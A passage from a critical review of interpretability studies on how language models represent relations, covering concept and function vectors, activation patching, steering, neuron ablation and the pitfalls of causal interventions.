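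The two rankings are still related, however. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, so two random sets of 100 would share about ten, but the top 100 heads in the two rankings share 28. In the 70-billion-parameter version, which has 5,120 heads, chance would give about two shared heads, and the rankings share six. Heads that group relations well are more likely than others to affect the answer, but most of the top 100 heads in one ranking are not in the top 100 of the other.

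The target table marks two prompts only as having the same relation or different ones, so the method does not test degrees of similarity. In the table, opposites differ from synonyms as much as they differ from plurals. A head that placed synonyms closer to opposites than to plurals, as people might, would not score higher for it. High scores therefore show that a head separates the relations, but not whether it arranges them as people would. Replacing the zeros that mark different relations with human ratings of how similar those relations are would make the method test degrees of similarity.

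A target with only two values also limits the correlation. With three equally common relations, even a head that separated them perfectly would reach a ρ of only about 0.82. The best head in the 2025 study reached 0.75 on opposites, categories and translations, which is close to that limit.

### "Previous" and "next"

Opiełka and colleagues found no such heads for two other relations, "previous" and "next". They tested these with familiar lists (Monday:Tuesday) and with rows of symbols, where the model had to find the letter or word just before or after an asterisk. The larger Llama answered 98% of the list questions and 62% of the symbol questions correctly, but the best head scored 0.16. The vectors grouped prompts by the kind of list or symbol instead of by relation.

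The researchers connect this with the altered alphabets that Lewis and Mitchell used. Llama 3.1 70B solved 35% of the letter puzzles with the ordinary alphabet, 10% with two letters moved, and none with ten or twenty moved. Its concept vectors for these puzzles also formed a group separate from those for the other tasks involving "next".

A shared representation of "next" might help a model generalise, but the comparison doesn't establish that its absence causes the failures. There may be no correct representation to find on puzzles that the model never solves. The tasks also differ in more than format, since the model has to recall the order of the days to continue from Monday, but has to search the prompt to find the word after an asterisk. A solver could reasonably use two procedures for these tasks, even though English uses "next" for both. Opiełka and colleagues also note that their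 method detects only linear structure.

### Steering with both kinds of vector

Opiełka and colleagues wrote ambiguous prompts to compare the effects of the two kinds of vector. In each prompt, some examples pair an English word with its opposite, and the others pair an English word with its French translation. The last word of one prompt is "salty". Without an added vector, Llama 3.1 70B gives a probability of 49% to "sa", the start of the French word "salé", and 2% to "sweet". They then added an antonym vector to the hidden state at the last token. The table shows the largest changes in probability, in percentage points.

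| Prompts that supplied the antonym vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English open-ended | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| French open-ended | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

"Su" and "dou" begin French words for sweet, "sucré" and "doux", and the bracket begins the letter answers in the multiple-choice prompts. So the function vector reproduced the language or layout of its source prompts, while the concept vector led to the English opposite each time.

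This example covers a single word, but the broader results are similar. Function vectors raised the probability of the right answer more when they came from English open-ended prompts, which match the ambiguous prompts. Concept vectors had smaller effects that depended less on which prompts they came from. The researchers measured this consistency by computing the KL divergence between the model's probabilities after adding vectors from different formats. The divergence was lower for concept vectors in all four models. In a version with Spanish opposites and English translations, concept vectors from English prompts steered the model to Spanish opposites. The vectors evidently strengthened the relation "opposite of", while the prompt determined the language.

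Function vectors also carried information about language in a rather general form. Vectors from Spanish prompts pushed the larger models towards French translations almost as strongly as vectors from French prompts did.

To get these effects, the researchers had to multiply the vectors by 10 or 15. They had tried several strengths and numbers of heads on antonym prompts, which makes "salty" a favourable example. Because of the amplification, the tests show how a model responds to an unusually strong signal, which it may not receive in normal use. In the 2025 study by Opiełka and colleagues, concept vectors from multiple-choice prompts had almost no effect, so whether these vectors work across formats depends on the set-up.

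Concept vectors are also weak when the prompt contains no examples. In the 2025 study, antonym function vectors produced correct answers in about 50% of cases in the smaller Llama and 58% in the larger one, compared with 14% and 2% for concept vectors. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that a function vector can start a task, while a concept vector can only strengthen a relation already in the prompt.

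### Do the grouping heads affect the answer?

Concept vectors sometimes represent the correct relation even when the model's answer is wrong. In the 2025 study, Llama answered 132 of 300 open-ended prompts incorrectly, but the concept vectors for many of those prompts still grouped with the correct relation. A model may represent that a prompt is about opposites but fail to produce the opposite of a particular word. Some answers marked wrong may also be reasonable ones that differ from the answer in the data.

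Activation patching did not identify the concept heads in any format. Opiełka and colleagues offer two explanations. Concept heads may detect the relation and pass it to the function-vector heads, which then carry out the task. Alternatively, the concept heads may form a separate backup route that normally has little influence.

Patching restores one head at a time, so it can miss heads that have an effect only together. This limitation is relevant to both explanations. For example, if a later layer needs the outputs of five heads to detect "opposite of", restoring one of them will hardly change the answer, and all five will score near zero.

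Removing heads in large groups avoids this problem. Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026), in *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, did this in 17 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The task was to complete abstract patterns such as AAABAAA, where the next element is B, so the results may not carry over to relations between words. They ranked each model's heads by patching and by RSA, zeroed the outputs of more and more top-ranked heads, and compared the model's accuracy with its accuracy after removing the same number of random heads.

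Removing function-vector heads lowered accuracy the most. With 12.5% of heads removed, accuracy was 42.6 percentage points lower than after random removal, the largest gap for this set. The largest gap for concept heads was 20.7 points, with 19.5% of heads removed. Averaged over the first 30% of heads, removing either set lowered accuracy more than random removal did in all 17 models. Concept heads therefore contribute to performance on this task, roughly half as much as function-vector heads if measured by the largest gap. The claim that they play no causal role is too strong, at least for patterns.

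A model's accuracy can also fall while the relational information remains. Pinier and colleagues removed 130 heads from Llama 3.1 70B that attend mainly to repeated symbols. The model's accuracy dropped by 5.5 points, but a classifier could still identify the pattern every time from the outputs of later concept heads.

The same study also used RSA to compare each head's outputs for eight patterns with recordings of electrical brain activity from people doing a similar task with pictures. A head's similarity to the recordings was almost unrelated to its patching score (average ρ = 0.017 across the models). The correlation between this similarity and the score that picks out concept heads averaged 0.10 and ranged from −0.20 to 0.33. A close match with human data is therefore a poor guide to which heads matter most for the answer.

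Across these studies, the heads that best group prompts by relation are mostly different from those with the largest effect on the answer. A researcher who selects heads by how well they separate opposites from synonyms will find heads from which the relation is easy to read, but will miss most of those with the greatest influence on the answer.

### Fine-tuned vectors

Kang, Wu and Lu, in *Relational Knowledge Distillation Using Fine-tuned Function Vectors* (2026), tried to improve function vectors by training them. They add a relation's function vector at layer 12, give the model a word such as "rich", and adjust the vector so that the correct answer, "poor", becomes more probable. The model's own parameters stay fixed. A penalty keeps the vector from growing too long:

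loss = −log P(poor | rich, v) + λ|v|

The vector has only as many trainable parameters as a hidden state has dimensions, so it needs little training data. Some relations needed only about 20 word pairs, and the 79 SemEval relations had ten pairs each for this step.

On 15 simple relations, such as opposites and capitals, GPT-J answered 5% of questions correctly without examples, 54% with the original function vectors and 87% with the fine-tuned ones. For LLaMA 3.1 8B, the figures were 3%, 66% and 90%. On the SemEval relations, where a correct answer anywhere in the model's top five counted, GPT-J scored 9%, 30% and 61%. Training generally worked better when it started from the original function vectors than from random ones.

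Fine-tuning also changed which words the vectors promote. For plurals, the original vector promoted plural nouns such as "balls" and "frogs", and the fine-tuned one promoted the word "plural" as well.

### Comparing the vectors with human judgements

Unlike concept vectors, fine-tuned vectors have been tested against degrees of similarity. Kang and colleagues used the two tables of human dissimilarities from Ichien and colleagues. They gave each word pair to a model in an unfinished analogy, such as "tall:short::", and added a function vector at layer 12. They recorded the outputs of layer 13's attention heads at the last colon and correlated the dissimilarities between these outputs with the human dissimilarities. The table gives Pearson's r for each experiment.

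| Model | 1: alone | 1: function vector | 1: fine-tuned | 2: alone | 2: function vector | 2: fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.574 | 0.778 | 0.807 | 0.584 | 0.730 | 0.822 |
| GPT-J | 0.423 | 0.779 | 0.788 | 0.611 | 0.668 | 0.831 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 0.693 | 0.816 | 0.846 | 0.730 | 0.658 | 0.747 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 0.670 | 0.811 | 0.864 | 0.620 | 0.645 | 0.749 |

Kang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuned vectors capture relations more as humans do. The strength of the evidence for this depends on which vector they added for each pair, which they do not report. If they added the "contrast" vector to east:west and the "cause-purpose" vector to study:learn, they put part of the human grouping into the model themselves.

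For example, suppose two pairs of opposites have head outputs of (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0), with a cosine of 0. If adding the "contrast" vector changes both outputs by (0, 0, 2, 0), their cosine rises to 0.8. If a pair with another relation receives a different vector that changes its output by (0, 0, 0, 2), its cosine with the others stays at 0. The outputs form groups only because the researcher chose the vectors knowing which pairs belonged together.

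Two details suggest that the choice of vector followed the known relations. For the SemEval data, the original function vectors exist only for the ten broad types, not for individual relations or pairs. Kang and colleagues also report that adding these vectors left the activations tightly grouped by type, which would not be expected if every pair had received the same vector.

The pattern of results is consistent with this. In the first experiment, where people had clearly separated the three types, the type vectors raised the correlation in every model. In the second, where people's arrangements fitted the types less well, the vectors raised the correlation only slightly for GPT-J and LLaMA 3.1 and lowered it from 0.730 to 0.658 for LLaMA 2.

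Fine-tuned vectors exist for each of the 79 relations, so choosing them by relation would supply the finer grouping too. The distances between these vectors could still reflect what the model has learned, because the labels indicate only that two relations differ, not by how much. However, all the relations of one type start from the same vector, so some similarity between their fine-tuned vectors may remain from that starting point. This could also explain why relations of the same SemEval type lie close together in a plot of the vectors.

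Another concern is that the word pairs in the human experiments and the training pairs both come from SemEval. Kang and colleagues do not report removing the experimental pairs from the training data. Removing them had considerably lowered BART's correlations with the same tables.

Several controls could settle the matter, such as correlating the human tables with a table that contains only the relation labels, or giving each relation a random vector of the same length as its fine-tuned one. If either control gave correlations close to the 0.79 and 0.83 for GPT-J, we could infer little from the high correlations about how the model represents relations.

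The figures for the unaided models avoid this problem because nothing was added to those models, but they are lower. GPT-J's 0.423 and 0.611 are barely higher than the 0.387 and 0.602 reached by word2vec vectors for the individual words, so similarity between the words could explain most of its match. LLaMA 2, at 0.693 and 0.730, does clearly better than the word vectors in both experiments, and LLaMA 3.1 does so in the first. These unaided results are the better evidence that a model's own activations reflect degrees of relational similarity, although Kang and colleagues did not control for word similarity.

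### Mixing vectors for unfamiliar analogies

Many analogies involve a relation that has no function vector of its own, so Kang and colleagues combined the fine-tuned vectors for 118 relations into a composite function vector for each new pair. For nose:scent::antenna:?, they inserted the relation vectors one at a time, gave the model "nose", and recorded the probability of "scent". They used a softmax to turn the 118 probabilities into one weight per relation, then applied a linear adjustment, trained on 2,430 other analogies, to account for overlap between relations. Finally, they inserted the weighted sum of the vectors while the model completed the analogy.

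Here the method estimates the relation from the word pair, without a supplied label. The table gives the percentage of analogies for which the right word was among the model's top five. The near and far analogies are two sets of 40 problems from a study by Green and colleagues. The SAT questions are posed without their answer choices.

| Model | Near: alone | Near: composite | Far: alone | Far: composite | SAT: alone | SAT: composite |
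|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 50.0 | 58.5 | 22.5 | 44.5 | 19.8 | 28.6 |
| GPT-J | 75.0 | 78.0 | 42.5 | 61.0 | 33.4 | 49.1 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 77.5 | 74.5 | 60.0 | 74.5 | 51.9 | 56.3 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 87.5 | 85.0 | 57.5 | 74.0 | 52.7 | 58.8 |

The improvement was greatest on far analogies such as blindness:sight::poverty:money, where the two pairs come from different domains. Each problem counts for 2.5 points, and the results varied considerably between training runs. On the SAT questions, the two LLaMA models gained 4.4 and 6.1 points. Both gains are smaller than the uncertainty of about 9 points that Kang and colleagues give for each score.

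The composite vectors sometimes made models worse at easy analogies. LLaMA 3.1's accuracy on the BATS questions about derived word forms (able:unable) fell from 95.7% to 87.0%, and its accuracy on the factual questions fell from 87.4% to 82.4%. Kang and colleagues suggest that larger models solve near analogies by association, and that the vectors interfere with this by steering the models towards the relation.

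That account assumes that the composite vector identifies the relation, which is uncertain from the results. The paper's formula applies the softmax to the probabilities themselves, which lie between 0 and 1. Even if a pair fitted one relation perfectly and the other 117 not at all, the right relation would get a weight of only 2.3%, and each of the others would get 0.8%. Before the linear adjustment, the composite vector would be close to a plain average of all 118 vectors. Yet without that adjustment it still raised accuracy on far analogies to 56.5% in GPT-J, 75.0% in LLaMA 2 and 72.0% in LLaMA 3.1, nearly as high as with the adjustment or slightly higher.

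An average of many relation vectors might help simply by prompting the model to answer with one related word. Inserting the same average for every analogy, whatever its first pair, would test this. If it worked as well as the composite vectors, the gains would come from this general effect. If the composite vectors did better, they would be good evidence that a model can use a mixture of known relations to represent a new one.

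## Changing hidden states and neurons during relational tasks

Adding a relation vector to a model's activations shows how the model responds to an extra signal. Researchers study how a model uses its own hidden states when it solves an analogy or recalls a fact by blocking, replacing or deleting parts of the computation and checking whether the answer changes.

### Following a relation through a word analogy

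In *The Curious Case of Analogies*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2025) used prompts such as "Persuasion is to Jane Austen as 1984 is to", where the answer is George Orwell. They tested Llama-2-13B, Gemma-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, and kept only analogies for which the model stated both facts correctly when asked directly. They also dropped analogies that the model could complete without "Jane Austen" or without the whole first pair, because "1984" alone may suggest Orwell. For each model, they then drew 500 analogies it had completed correctly and 500 it had not.

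The researchers first stopped the last token from attending to one earlier position at a time, over a band of neighbouring layers. Blocking "Persuasion" made little difference. Blocking "Jane Austen" or "1984" in the middle to upper layers clearly lowered accuracy, so the information the model uses from the first pair has probably reached "Jane Austen" by those layers. In the failed analogies, blocking the word "as" also had a strong effect, mostly in the early to middle layers. For these analogies the researchers counted any change in the generated text, which is easier to cause than a change from right to wrong. The effect sizes for failed and successful analogies therefore can't be compared.

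The researchers examined the hidden states with Patchscopes, a method that copies a hidden state into another prompt and uses the model's output to infer what the state contains. For the state at "Jane Austen", the new prompt gave examples such as "Japan is to Tokyo: capital of" and ended with "Persuasion is to x", with the state in place of x. If the model continued with "author of", the researchers counted the relation as present. They used a different prompt to test whether the state still contained facts about Jane Austen herself.

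Facts about the individual names were present in both the correct and the failed analogies until the upper layers. The relation was much harder to recover from the failed analogies, and Lee and colleagues conclude that missing relational information distinguishes wrong answers from right ones.

The test can't fully support this, because the second prompt also contains "Persuasion". The model could identify Jane Austen from the copied state and work out the relation again. For the state at "1984", the prompt included the answer, George Orwell. The two groups also consist of different analogies, and the failed ones may contain pairs whose relation is harder to name.

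### Extracting the relation or applying it

A model could fail to complete an analogy because it doesn't extract the relation "author of" from the first pair, or because it doesn't apply that relation to the novel 1984. Lee and colleagues tried to distinguish these failures using analogies about authors, composers and official languages. They replaced the first pair in each failed analogy with a pair from a successful analogy that had the same relation. If the model then answered correctly, it had presumably failed to extract the relation from the original pair. If the answer was still wrong, they copied the hidden state of the pair's second name to the position of "as", to help the relation reach the rest of the prompt.

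The table gives the results as percentages of all the errors tested.

| Model | Repaired by a new first pair | Repaired by patching afterwards | Not repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 32.3 | 17.5 | 50.2 |
| Gemma-7B | 38.4 | 23.5 | 38.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 35.6 | 19.7 | 44.7 |

Patching repaired 26% to 38% of the errors that remained after the first step. Lee and colleagues conclude that both extracting a relation and applying it are hard for models, whereas people mainly struggle to extract it.

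Both kinds of failure probably occur, but the proportions are uncertain. The patching figures are for whichever combination of source and target layers worked best. Llama-2-13B has 40 layers, which gives 1,600 combinations, and the best of them will repair some errors by luck. Some wrong answers might also become right after almost any disturbance, but Lee and colleagues don't report how often a state from an unrelated analogy would repair an error, or how often a new first pair would spoil a correct answer.

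The most effective patches copied hidden states from the early and middle layers of the second name into the early layers of "as". The copied information then passed through more layers than it normally would, so the patches may work by adding processing rather than by reopening a blocked route.

### When the relation takes effect

Agarwal (2026), in *Relation Before Entity*, used patching in four models to find when the relation and the entity each appear as the model forms an answer. The prompts named the relation in words, and covered opposites, plurals and past tenses as well as facts. In the most informative test, Agarwal copied the last token's hidden state from a prompt about the language of Japan into the same position in a prompt about the capital of France. If the state contained only the relation, the model should answer "French". If it already contained the answer to the Japan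 prompt, the model should answer "Japanese".

When a hidden state was copied from another prompt at the best middle layer, the models applied that prompt's relation to the original subject in 79% to 86% of cases and gave that prompt's answer in at most 11%. At later layers, they mostly gave the other prompt's answer. The middle-layer state therefore contains the relation in a form the models can apply to a different subject, which is stronger evidence than being able to identify the relation with a probe.

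The table shows the first layer at which patches from a prompt with a different relation or subject changed the answer to match it in more than 40% of cases.

| Model | Layers in the model | Relation takes effect | Subject takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 6 | 18 |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 10 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 16 | 32 |
| Phi-2 | 32 | 14 | 24 |

The order was the same at every threshold from 20% to 50%, but the gap shrank from 10–16 layers to 4–10 layers at 50%.

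Information about the subject is available in much earlier layers at the subject's own token. In the early layers, replacing the hidden state at "France" with the one at "Japan" changed the answer in 90% to 100% of cases, while patching the last token almost never did. This fits the account in which facts about a subject accumulate in its hidden state before the model selects one. *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a related separation in Gemma-3-27B, which appears to represent the relationships in a family tree independently of the names.

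### Alignment between stories

Lee and colleagues also studied analogies between short stories. Each question had a source story, an analogous story that shared few words with the source, and a distractor that shared many of the source's nouns. To get a question right, a model had to pick the analogous story with the options in both orders. The models got between 150 and 219 of the 360 questions right, compared with about 90 expected from guessing.

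Linear probes on the outputs of attention heads could tell analogous pairs of stories from pairs that only sounded similar, with an average accuracy of 82.9% in layers 20 to 30 of the Qwen model. The researchers also defined a mutual alignment score to measure how well two stories correspond. They computed the cosine similarity between every token of one story and every token of the other, counted the pairs in which each token was the other's closest match, and divided this count by the number of tokens in the shorter story.

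The cosines below are invented, for a story about water in a house and another about air in the lungs.

| | air | lungs | windpipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| water | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| house | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| pipes | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

"Water" and "air" are each other's closest match, and so are "house" and "lungs". The closest match for "pipes" is "air", which is closer to "water", so "pipes" has no partner. The score is 2/3, or 0.67.

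When the model answered correctly, the source story aligned better with the analogous story than with the distractor, and the difference was largest in the middle layers. When it answered wrongly, the source story aligned better with the distractor in most layers.

The score is graded in that it can take many values between 0 and 1, but it ignores how strong each match is. For example, raising the cosine between house and lungs to 0.9 would leave the score at 0.67. It also matches tokens rather than relations, so commas and common words can count as much as water and air. Lee and colleagues compared the score with whether the model answered correctly, not with human ratings of how analogous two stories are. The result is correlational because nobody altered the alignment to see whether the answer changed.

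Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, found a similar pattern with artificial analogies. They trained small transformers on two sets of entities with the same relations, and tested whether the models could find each entity's counterpart in the other set. The models succeeded only after the vectors of matching entities had moved closer together. They then found the counterpart roughly by adding a fixed vector, much as in the parallelogram model. In the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, the hidden states of matching entities moved closer together in the later layers while the correct answer became more probable. They acknowledge that much of this evidence is correlational too. Their measure adds up the squared distances between matching entities, so it would also fall if all the hidden states moved closer together.

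### Neurons whose removal harms one relation

Relational information may also depend on individual neurons, each of which outputs a single number. In *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for such neurons in the feed-forward blocks of the 7- and 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 models. They used 12 of the factual relations that Hernandez and colleagues collected, such as a company's chief executive and a person's father.

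For each relation, they took prompts that the model answered correctly and added four times as many prompts about other relations. They averaged each neuron's output over the tokens of each prompt, ranked the prompts by this average, and used average precision to measure how close to the top the relation's own prompts came. To compute it, they went to each of the relation's prompts in the ranking, took the share of prompts from the top down to that point that belonged to the relation, and averaged these shares. If a relation has two prompts and they rank first and third, the shares are 1/1 and 2/3, and the average precision is 0.83. A neuron unrelated to the relation would score about 0.2, because one prompt in five belongs to the relation.

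The researchers set the outputs of the 3,000 highest-scoring neurons (out of 835,584 in the smaller model) to zero and tested 50 new facts for each relation. Accuracy fell clearly for most relations, but removing 3,000 random neurons changed it little. Most of the selected neurons were in the middle layers.

Liu and colleagues conclude that these neurons respond to the relation itself, since the new facts had different subjects. But the new prompts used the same wording, so a neuron that responds to the word "CEO" would pass the test. For relations with few answers, such as the continent of a landmark, the two sets of facts must also share answers.

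Tests with translated prompts partly answer the objection about wording. The researchers selected neurons with English prompts only, then tested the smaller model in German, Spanish, French, Chinese and Japanese. Removing the neurons lowered accuracy in nearly every language, though the model was often poor at Chinese and Japanese to begin with. In one exception, removing the larger model's neurons for a landmark's country eliminated its accuracy on that relation in English but not in German.

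### Cumulative effects and improvements

Removing more neurons made the model get more facts wrong. In the smaller model, removing just 50 neurons lowered accuracy on stars and their constellations from 80% to 50%, but accuracy on people's occupations was still about 20% after 50,000 were removed.

Some neurons also seem to compensate for the loss of others. In the smaller model, 103 answers across the 12 relations stayed the same when the researchers removed the top 1,000 neurons but changed when they removed the top 3,000. When they removed only the neurons ranked 1,001 to 3,000, 25 of these answers changed. Most of the answers therefore changed only when both groups of neurons were missing.

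Facts that the models still recalled after 3,000 neurons were removed tended to be more common in Dolma, a large public text collection used as a substitute for Llama 2's unpublished training data. The difference was significant in the larger model (p = 0.03) but not in the smaller one (p = 0.11).

Removing one relation's neurons sometimes improved accuracy on another relation. In the smaller model, accuracy on questions about people's mothers rose when the neurons for any one of five of the 11 other relations were removed. Liu and colleagues suggest that some neurons interfere when the model handles other relations. That may be right, but each score is based on 50 facts, and they report changes as a share of the original accuracy. If a model originally got ten of the 50 mothers right, one more correct answer would count as a 10% improvement. Removing the neurons for a landmark's country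 also had opposite effects in the two models, improving accuracy on continents in the smaller model and reducing it in the larger one.

### Shared neurons as a measure of similarity

The number of neurons that two relations share could in principle measure how similar the relations are. It can range from 0 to 3,000. In the smaller model, two relations would share about 11 neurons by chance, but the relations father and mother share 2,053, and occupation and position in a sport share 297.

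Liu and colleagues don't compare these counts with human judgements of similarity, and some of their results suggest that the counts would be a poor measure of it. The father and mother relations have many of the same people as subjects, which may explain part of their overlap. The relations for company headquarters and chief executives also share many neurons, apparently because both concern companies. Both models had learned from the same data, but the pattern of overlap was very different in the larger one, where relations about places shared many neurons. Either the two models organise relations differently or the method is sensitive to something else.

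The selection method also makes it harder to find neurons shared by similar relations. A neuron that responded only to "father" and "mother" prompts, and equally to both, would score about 0.73 for "father" if the other 11 relations supplied equal numbers of comparison prompts, because the "mother" prompts would count as errors. A neuron that responded only to "father" prompts would score 1. The overlap between two relations therefore depends on which other relations are in the study.

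Another way to measure how closely two relations are connected is to remove the neurons for one and see how much this affects questions about the other. This effect can be asymmetric. Removing the neurons for a person's sport badly affects questions about the position they play, but the reverse is not true, presumably because the model needs the sport to work out the position. Relations that share many neurons may hardly affect each other, so this measure doesn't always agree with neuron overlap. A proper test would collect human ratings for all 66 pairs of relations and check whether either measure predicts them after controlling for shared subjects and types of answer.

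### States that a model never produces

Agarwal had to swap hidden states to show whether the relation or the subject determined his models' answers at each layer, because probes might have found both at almost any depth. But an intervention shows how a model behaves in an altered state, which may differ from how it behaves normally.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that common interventions often create states outside a model's normal range. Suppose all natural states lie within a circle of radius 1. Patching the first entry of the natural state (1, 0) into another natural state, (0, 1), gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle at a distance of 1.41 from the centre. This is harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but misleading if the unusual state activates a pathway that the model doesn't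 normally use, even when the answer is the one the researcher expected. Copying a middle-layer state for "Jane Austen" into an early layer at "as", or multiplying a concept vector by 15, plausibly creates such states.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how to detect this problem. They planted hidden pathways in four models of up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways stayed inactive on all normal test prompts, and the researchers could switch them off to see which interventions had depended on them. Two common measures of how far a patched state lies from natural states were nearly useless for identifying the successful patches that depended on a planted pathway. On a pronoun task, the measures did worse than chance, so the misleading patches tended to lie closer to natural states than the sound ones did.

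A better test restricts later neurons to their natural ranges and checks whether the answer stays the same. This worked well when the hidden pathway pushed individual neurons outside those ranges, but was unreliable when only the combination of values was unusual.

Searching for an effective intervention makes the problem worse. One method learns which direction to patch. On the pronoun task, 81% to 100% of its successes came mainly through planted pathways when those pathways used neurons outside their normal ranges. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions showed signs of the problem. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did in one test, in which Liu and Chen had barred the search from the direction that the model seemed to use.

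### Side effects and compensation

Removing components that support one relation can also reduce accuracy on others, which testing only the first relation would miss. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) reports that removing a circuit for countries and their capitals lowered top-three accuracy on stars and constellations from 85.6% to 41.7%, but hardly changed accuracy on products and the companies that make them. Top-ten accuracy on constellations fell only from 89.2% to 80.6%, so the correct answer often dropped out of the top three but stayed in the top ten.

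The opposite error occurs when removing an important component has little effect because others compensate. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) examined eight attention heads in GPT-2 small that earlier work had identified as backups. Ranking heads by the effect of removing each one from the intact model scored 0.60 at identifying the backups, where 0.5 is a random order and 1 is perfect. Ranking them by how much their effect grew after the main heads were removed raised the score to 0.94. Removing heads one at a time therefore has the same weakness as patching them one at a time.

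This compensation need not mean that a model reacts to damage. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the apparent backups were already opposing the removed component. They studied how four models judge whether a statement is true, and varied the signal λ from a few important neurons between 1 (normal) and −1 (the value for the opposite verdict). Other units' contributions to the correct verdict changed almost in a straight line:

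contribution = a + γλ

If a is 0.5 and γ is −2, the unit contributes −1.5 normally and 0.5 when λ is 0. It seems to compensate, although its rule has not changed. Of the 81 units that the important neurons could influence, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those slopes were negative. The researchers had selected units whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood, so the proportions may differ in other units. The researchers did not test neurons for relations.

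Their analysis still matters for such neurons, because an output of zero is not necessarily neutral. If a neuron's output is 3 for true statements and 1 for false ones, the neutral value is 2, and setting the output to 0 pushes the model past its normal state for a false statement. Liu and colleagues set the outputs of all the neurons they selected to zero, so the strength of the intervention may have varied between neurons and prompts. Zeroing 3,000 neurons for each of two relations may therefore not test the two relations equally.
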